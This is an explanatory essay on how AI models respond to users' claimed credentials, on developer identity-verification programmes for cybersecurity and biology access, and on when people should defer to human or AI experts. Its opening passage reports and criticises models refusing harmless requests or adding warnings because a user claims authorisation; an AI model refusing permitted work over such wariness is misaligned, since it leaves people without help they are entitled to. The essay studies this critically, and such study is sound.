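Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of authorisation may mark a request as sensitive, or may resemble the false claims that attackers make to trick models. If so, some wariness could be rational. Suppose one in 100 people who ask for help with a sensitive task means harm. If half of those people claim to be authorised, and only 5% of honest users do, then about one in 11 people who make the claim means harm. But this risk can't justify refusing a harmless request, because the answer does no harm whoever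 receives it.

A user's stated identity can also change answers that a model doesn't refuse to give. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmless medical questions to five larger open-weight models. Answers averaged 188 words when the user gave no identity, 259 for a patient, and 268 for either a physician or a researcher. Stating any identity made answers longer, but claiming to be an expert rather than a patient made almost no difference. Sadi and colleagues measured length, not quality, so the longer answers may not have been better.

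Sadi and colleagues also asked 50 harmless questions about safety and counted how many answers contained a warning. The rates were 90.8% with no stated identity, 99.2% for patients, 94.4% for physicians and 89.6% for researchers. They had predicted that experts would get fewer warnings, but neither expert identity clearly reduced them. Keeping the warnings is sensible when a claim is unverified, since a real physician can read an unneeded warning in a few seconds, while leaving one out could hurt somebody who is only pretending to be a physician. The higher rate for patients is hard to interpret because the patient also mentioned a new prescription, which itself calls for caution.

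### Checking credentials outside the conversation

Some developers now verify users themselves and adjust the safeguards on their accounts, so the model doesn't have to judge a claim in a prompt. OpenAI launched such a programme for cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that a request to find weaknesses in code could come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them.

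The programme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for common defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced security testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes checks of government ID, further bank-style identity checks, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Individuals must also protect their account with a physical security key. The ID check links the account to a real person, and the key makes it more likely that the same person is still using it months later. Organisations may have to describe their security work and capabilities, and OpenAI considers the risks and the intended use before it approves anyone.

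Approved users get fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware or checking that a repair has worked. The safeguards still block password theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

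How much verification changes a model's responses depends heavily on the access tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less and available only through Red access, completed 95.0%. For these requests, verification mattered almost entirely because it gave people access to a different model. The test provides little evidence about the everyday defensive work that Blue is meant for.

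People who turn off their account's security settings, or no longer have a qualifying key on it, can lose approval and may have to verify their identity again. OpenAI doesn't promise to restore access, and its support staff can't override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. The company also admits that a technical error in its verification process caused some people to lose Blue access. They too had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

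OpenAI's biology access programme accepts only organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to show that the research fits their institution's mission. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. An approved organisation may use the models only for the research in its application, and it must report any misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its own discretion.

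Anthropic has a similar scheme for cybersecurity, the *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals can join only the lowest tier, which covers defensive work, after showing a government ID and describing what they do. The middle tier is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. The highest is for those that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and keeps the safeguards on biology in place. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

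For the middle tier, Anthropic accepts some professional certificates in security testing as evidence, so an AI developer is relying on the organizations that issue credentials to people. A company's in-house team without certificates can instead qualify with task-specific evidence, either published research or a redacted report of a past test.

A verified credential is better evidence than a typed claim because it is harder for dishonest people to get. Suppose again that one in 100 people seeking help with a sensitive task means harm. If they all apply, and the developer approves 60% of the honest ones and 2% of those who mean harm, only about one in 3,000 approved users means harm. Verification also makes users aware that the developer has their names and can monitor what they do, which a typed claim doesn't do.

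An ID check establishes who someone is but not what they intend, and the model usually can't tell whether an approved user has permission to test a particular system. An approved user can also be wrong about a technical question, so approval gives the model no reason to abandon its own answer.

### Capable people who can't get approval

In the same example, the developer turns away 40% of the honest applicants. The standard safeguards now apply to them and to nearly everyone who means harm, and the proportion of unapproved people who mean harm rises from 1% to about 2.4%. If the developer responded by tightening those safeguards, honest people without approval would be worse off than before the programme existed, although they would still outnumber those who mean harm by about 40 to one.

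Some of these people may be highly skilled. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user named Alenezi writes on OpenAI's forum that he is a certified bug bounty hunter (someone who earns rewards for reporting security flaws) and that his ID check keeps failing. Another user had trouble on two kinds of device and succeeded on a third. These are only anecdotes, but they show that applicants can fail for reasons unrelated to skill or honesty. People in regions where OpenAI doesn't offer the programme can't get approval at all.

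An independent researcher who passes every check still has less access than an employee of an approved company. Individuals can't apply for OpenAI's Red access, and by late 2026 Blue access no longer reduced refusals on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a still more specialised model, for which even organisations with Red access need separate approval. At Anthropic, a small testing firm without accreditation or similar proof of its work needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work for clients.

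The companies have a reasonable argument for favouring organisations over individuals. Anthropic's higher tiers require background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Most of these requirements concern supervision, and a researcher working alone has no colleague to notice misuse. She may be as competent and honest as anyone at an approved firm, but the developer has fewer ways to find out if it misjudged her.

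Attackers don't need approval, though. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers think the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This objection is strongest where such models can already do the harmful task, because refusing an honest researcher then prevents little harm, and weaker where only the restricted models can do it.

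OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations, but outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI is approving the right people without knowing how many honest applicants it turns down and how many approved users later misuse their access.

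## When should a non-expert defer to a certified expert, human or AI?

A patient choosing between two experts can usually do much less to check them than an AI developer, which can ask for documents before it trusts a user. Suppose one licensed pharmacist tells her that her two medicines are safe together, and another tells her they aren't. To judge which is right, she seems to need the knowledge she went to them for.

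The problem is old. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a man pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this went too far. The patient may not know a pharmacist's reasons for an answer, but she can have reasons of her own for thinking that the pharmacist's are good. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could look for:

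- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- whether other experts agree with her
- how other experts rate her, including any credentials they have given her
- interests or biases that might distort her answer
- her track record

Goldman counts credentials as appraisals by other experts. Examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider fundamental, so a licence is a sign that its holder broadly agrees with people already in the field. It helps a patient choose between a pharmacist and someone with no pharmacy training, but not between two pharmacists with the same licence.

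The pharmacists' arguments are hard for her to use, because most of what they say will be *esoteric*, Goldman's term for claims that she can't tell are true or false. She might still notice that one of them answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, though he admits that skilled debaters can fake it.

In his essay *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann gives almost no weight to how well an expert performs in a debate. He describes a German television debate from January 2019 about whether low levels of nitrogen oxides from traffic are harmful. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist who doubted that they are, was quick and appealed to common sense. His opponent, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly and cited numbers and many studies. Both were professors, and the audience was baffled. Yet a short online search would have shown that only the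 epidemiologist did research on nitrogen oxides, and that the great majority of scientists in the field agreed with him.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

### Who certifies the certifier?

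A credential shifts the patient's problem from judging the expert to judging whoever issued the credential. If she can't judge a pharmacist, she probably can't judge the examiners either, or whoever appointed them. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, points out that people can set up sham institutions to issue credentials, and that everyone who pays gets an "excellent" in some professional ratings. It can take expertise to tell these from legitimate credentials and ratings.

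Goldman argues that non-experts can test experts because some esoteric claims later become easy to check. In 2000, only an astronomer could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, someone who can't mend an air conditioner can tell when a repair has worked. If an expert keeps getting such things right, and each question had many possible answers, luck is a poor explanation. People can then extend some trust to those whom this expert has trained or vouches for, because the chain of certifiers ends in results that anyone can see.

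This works better for a profession than for one of its members. The patient can see that modern medicine cures infections that used to kill people, which is a reason to trust medical training in general, but she can't see how one pharmacist's past answers turned out. Guerrero adds that public records of individual experts are patchy and often consist of the expert's own publicity. Grundmann notes that mathematicians and philosophers make few checkable predictions, and that scientists confirm many of theirs in laboratories, with results laypeople can't follow.

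In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Elizabeth Anderson argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can assess experts well enough on scientific questions that matter to public policy. She uses climate change as her example. Bennett (2022) summarises her four criteria in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*. A layperson should look at the expert's academic credentials, giving most weight to those in the relevant field. She should look for signs of dishonesty, such as a conflict of interest or a habit of misrepresenting opponents. She should check whether the expert responds to criticism or merely repeats the same claims. Finally, she should find out whether the experts who pass these tests agree.

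Bennett thinks the criteria are workable but sometimes too demanding, as when Anderson suggests that laypeople consult meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Worsnip raises a deeper objection in *Deference to Experts*, that most of the criteria depend on the expert's standing among scientists and so won't persuade someone who believes that scientific institutions reward people for saying the climate is changing.

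Grundmann argues that appealing to consensus is circular, because a layperson can't count the experts on each side until she knows who the experts are. He suggests identifying experts by starting with membership of the scientific community. Laypeople can presume that science selects competent people as long as it is open to different views, competitive and self-critical. They should drop the presumption when they learn that science doesn't meet these conditions, as under Lysenkoism in the Soviet Union.

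This still requires trust in an institution, but it changes what the patient has to find out. She doesn't need to know any chemistry to see why letting the factories in Gujarat choose and pay their own pollution auditors was a bad idea. Journalists can report who chooses and pays an auditor, and laypeople can understand why it matters.

### Should the expert's judgment replace your own?

Once a patient has found a good expert, she has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority, holds that an authority's judgment *pre-empts* a layperson's reasons. The layperson still has them but no longer counts them, just as a driver stops at a red light without weighing the fine against her hurry. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that an expert is an adviser whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else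 the layperson knows.

Raz's main argument for pre-emption is that it gets more answers right. Suppose the patient would get 70% of yes-or-no questions about drugs right, while the licensed pharmacist from the worked example gets 87.8% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 35% of questions, and the pharmacist will be right in about three quarters of those disagreements. If the patient always defers, she too will be right 87.8% of the time. If she keeps her own answer in a random quarter of the disagreements, her score drops to about 83%.

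Lackey replies that people don't have to choose at random when to hold out. A better policy is to follow the expert except when one knows the expert is wrong. On yes-or-no questions, holding out improves the patient's score if she is right more than half the times she does it. Suppose she holds out only in the 10% of disagreements where she feels surest. If she is right in 95% of these, her score rises to about 91%, but if she is right in 30%, it falls to about 86%.

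Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether people can tell when they know better. As Worsnip explains, defenders of pre-emption can grant that a perfectly rational person would give her own view a little weight. They doubt that real people can do this without giving their own views too much. Güngör and colleagues' experiment on abortion supports them, since participants trusted an engineer who agreed with them as much as a doctor whose views they didn't know.

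In Zagzebski's own test case, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Suppose the licensed pharmacist gives this advice instead. A patient who weighs it might start by giving it one chance in a million of being right. The pharmacist's word multiplies the odds by 0.878/0.122, or about 7.2, which raises the chance to only about one in 140,000. She should refuse the pills and conclude that something is wrong with the pharmacist.

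Taken literally, pre-emption gives a terrible result, because the patient sets aside everything she believes about pills and the pharmacist's word alone makes the advice 88% likely to be right. Zagzebski answers that the patient trusts her belief that she shouldn't take so many pills more than her judgment that the pharmacist is a good guide, so the pharmacist stops being an authority for her. Lackey thinks the patient is then still weighing the pharmacist's word against her own beliefs. Lackey also asks how the patient could find the advice absurd after setting aside everything that makes it absurd.

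Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, doesn't accept Zagzebski's answer either, but he keeps a narrower form of pre-emption. He argues that an expert's judgment pre-empts only the layperson's reasons that fall within the expert's field. The patient can still use everything else she knows, and she needs no pharmacology to work out that nobody could swallow 4,000 pills an hour, which is more than one a second.

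The two views differ more over advice that sounds wrong only because of what the patient has picked up about medicine. Suppose the pharmacist tells her to take ten times her usual dose. Lackey would let her count her half-remembered knowledge against the advice, while Grundmann would not. In practice she also has the label on the box, which also comes from experts, so she has a reason to ask somebody else on either view. Some of the nurses in Hofling's experiment noticed such a label but trusted the doctor instead.

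Grundmann defends his view by pointing out that claims can seem absurd and still be true. If someone adds 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator, the rope will stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round. Most people guess that the gap would be almost zero. Suppose a woman is 95% sure of that guess and hears the right answer from a mathematician who is as reliable as the pharmacist. If she trusts her initial confidence, she will give the mathematician's answer only a 27% chance of being right. If she realises that her hunches about such puzzles are no better than a coin toss, she will give it an 88% chance.

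Weighing therefore works well for people who know how unreliable their hunches are. It is the better account of rational belief, because pre-emption gives sensible results in the case of the 4,000 pills only after its defenders add exceptions. But pre-emption may be the safer habit for someone who can't tell how good her own judgment is, if she has chosen the expert well. If she has chosen badly, pre-emption could leave her helpless. Lackey warns that people who stop gathering evidence because they have an authority have nothing to fall back on when they lose faith in that authority.

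### What a credential does not cover

A credential is a reason to defer only on matters the issuer tested. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term *epistemic trespassing* for experts who pass judgment outside their own field. Köhler had written a textbook on lung medicine, which is close enough to research on air pollution that viewers could easily have missed the difference. Worsnip's examples involve values as well as facts. An epidemiologist can say how a virus spreads, but has no special authority on how to balance the risk of infection against the harm of closing schools. Even an exam on something close to the patient's task can be a weak guide to performance on that task, and a trespasser's credential can be even less relevant.

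When certified experts disagree, their credentials may give a layperson no reason to prefer one over another. Worsnip reports Michael Huemer's argument that laypeople should then suspend judgment, because a question the experts together haven't answered must be very hard, and a layperson alone is even less likely to answer it. This is sound advice about what to believe, but a patient whose pharmacists disagree about whether two medicines are safe together must still decide whether to take both. If she can't choose between the pharmacists, she should compare the harm each mistake could do to her. Delaying one medicine until she has spoken to her doctor may do little harm, whereas a bad interaction could put her in hospital.

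Guerrero discusses experts who have something to gain from misleading people. He thinks this is common, since lawyers, mechanics and politicians all know more than the people they are trying to persuade. A licence is some evidence that a person is an expert, and better credentials may show which of two people is more expert. Neither is much evidence that an expert with something to gain is sincere, because professions usually punish only flagrant dishonesty. Agreement among many experts helps only if they don't all benefit from the same answer.

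Guerrero suggests giving experts a stake in being right. When people feared that the year 2000 date change would crash computers, the China Southern Airlines officials responsible for making its systems safe had to be flying on one of its planes at midnight. Such a stake gives experts a good reason to be honest, but only where the result is easy to see.

Even an honest expert with the right credential may not know what a patient should do. Bennett distinguishes *epistemic trust*, which is believing what someone says, from *recommendation trust*, which is believing one should do something because they recommend it. He describes a woman of 43 with breast cancer whose doctor explains the possible treatments and recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy. She can accept everything the doctor says about the treatments and still doubt that he understands what matters most to her. To follow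 his recommendation, she needs a reason to think it suits her values, which his medical licence does not give her.

### Can an AI system be an authority?

Philosophers usually define testimony as what a speaker intends to communicate, and today's AI systems probably have no such intentions. In 2025, Rico Hauswald considered the arguments for and against treating AI systems as epistemic authorities anyway. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, counts him among the philosophers who revise existing concepts to fit AI.

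Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, rejects the idea that large language models can be authorities. One of his arguments is that they can't be if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini had already argued in *Experts or Authorities* (2024) that high accuracy doesn't give an AI system genuine expertise. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge in terms of the knower's intellectual abilities and character. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, they think AI can have at most a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

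The case for deferring to an AI system is that accuracy may be all the patient needs. One of Zagzebski's tests for relying on an authority is whether the layperson judges she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out herself. An AI system could pass that test without having beliefs or intentions. The formula in the worked example doesn't require them either, since Bovens and Hartmann devised it for scientific instruments.

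Two of Grundmann's examples also help distinguish reliability from expertise. He imagines a man called Max who knows no advanced mathematics but can ask a brilliant friend anything. Max isn't an expert, but his answers are worth believing. The same would be true of a language model that only repeated good textbooks. The other example is the mathematician Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many hard problems without proofs. Other mathematicians had good reason to take his results seriously even though he couldn't justify them, so an AI system's inability to explain an answer doesn't make the answer worthless.

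Mizrahi's point about responsibility still matters, but it doesn't show that an AI system's answers are poor evidence. An AI system has no livelihood to lose, so the patient needs another reason to expect care from it, such as tests of what it refuses or a company that must pay for the system's mistakes. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* argues that revising concepts to suit AI does little to answer the important questions. This seems right for the patient, who needs to know how often the system is wrong regardless of what philosophers call it.

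The case for complete deference is weaker for a chatbot than for a pharmacist. Grundmann's argument for pre-emption depends partly on the expert having already considered whatever evidence the layperson has. A pharmacist can see that a customer is short of breath, but a chatbot may have only what the patient typed, and in Bean and colleagues' trial some users left out important symptoms. A patient who knows something relevant that the chatbot doesn't should weigh its answer against that knowledge.

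Lackey thinks experts should be able to answer questions and objections about what they tell people. A chatbot can do that at any hour, but its explanations help the patient only if she can check some of them. Their fluency is no better evidence of expertise than Köhler's was. It is also harder to notice when a chatbot goes outside its expertise, because it will answer questions in almost any field, and people are bad at guessing from one of its abilities which others it has. A chatbot's certificate gives people a reason to defer to it on the tasks the issuer tested and on little else.

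### When does a second opinion count?

Asking more pharmacists, or more copies of the chatbot, and going with the majority may help the patient very little. Goldman explains why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Someone who already knows what the guru thinks learns nothing more by hearing it from a thousand followers.

He shows this with Bayes' rule. If two experts both say that the medicines are safe, the patient should multiply her odds that they are safe by

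[P(first says safe | safe) / P(first says safe | unsafe)] × [P(second says safe | first says safe, safe) / P(second says safe | first says safe, unsafe)]

The second bracket is the factor by which the second opinion changes the odds. For a blind follower it is 1/1, so the odds don't change. They also don't change if someone repeats the first expert's view 80% of the time, whether it is true or false, because 0.8/0.8 is 1. The second expert's agreement adds support only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong.

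In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Worsnip reports a more limited reply by Lackey, who thinks real experts are seldom mere followers, because they check some of each other's work. Her reply gives the patient reason to expect some support from a second pharmacist, but copies of one AI model are much closer to Goldman's followers.

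Suppose a chatbot gives the right answer 87.8% of the time, like the licensed pharmacist, and the patient has no opinion of her own. One answer raises her confidence from 50% to 87.8%. If an equally reliable pharmacist who makes unrelated mistakes agrees, her confidence rises to 98%. Now suppose she asks a second copy of the chatbot instead, and nine in ten of the chatbot's mistakes come from something it learned wrongly, so every copy repeats them. If the second copy agrees, her confidence rises to only about 88.7%, and no number of further copies can raise it above 89%. Asking more copies helps catch occasional slips, but not errors they all share. Models from different companies may also share errors if they learned from the same material.

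A doctor can turn an AI system into a follower by telling it what she thinks. Going by the accuracy of the small DeepSeek-R1 model in Mammen and colleagues' experiment, agreement from a model that hasn't heard the doctor's diagnosis would multiply the odds that she is right by about 3.6. Agreement after hearing her diagnosis could multiply them by as little as 1.14. (The first figure assumes that the model spreads its own mistakes evenly over the wrong answers, and both assume that the doctor's mistakes aren't concentrated on questions the model also finds hard.)

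If 50 doctors put a question to the same chatbot and accept its answer, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that answer. Worsnip notes that majorities are good at finding the truth only when their members are independent enough, so widespread deference can make a consensus less informative. A patient who wants a real second opinion should ask someone who hasn't seen the first one and would reach an answer in a different way.

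### A track record that anyone can check

AI systems have one advantage over people in Goldman's scheme. Testers can deliberately create a track record for them by giving them thousands of cases with known outcomes. If a system's true error rate is 12.2%, a test on 10,000 typical questions would usually measure that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. With 66 cases, the average number of hospitalisations per doctor in Gray and colleagues' study, the margin would be about eight points.

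Other people can also repeat a certification test on an AI system if they have access to the same version. A patients' group that doubts the issuer can run the questions itself, so it has to rely on fewer certifiers. The group couldn't do this with a pharmacist, because it can't make her answer 10,000 questions and she would remember them if she were tested again.

The test is weaker evidence of expertise, however, if the AI system read the answers during training. Goldman's astronomer earns trust by predicting the eclipse before it happens. A system that has seen the answers is more like someone who reports the eclipse a week later. Testers therefore need questions that were never published, or whose answers became known only after training ended.

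They also need to know the right answers. That is possible for many questions about drug interactions, but not for whether the woman with breast cancer should accept harsher treatment for a better chance of survival, because that depends on what she values. A good record on medical facts is therefore a reason to believe what the system says about her treatments, but not to let it choose one for her.
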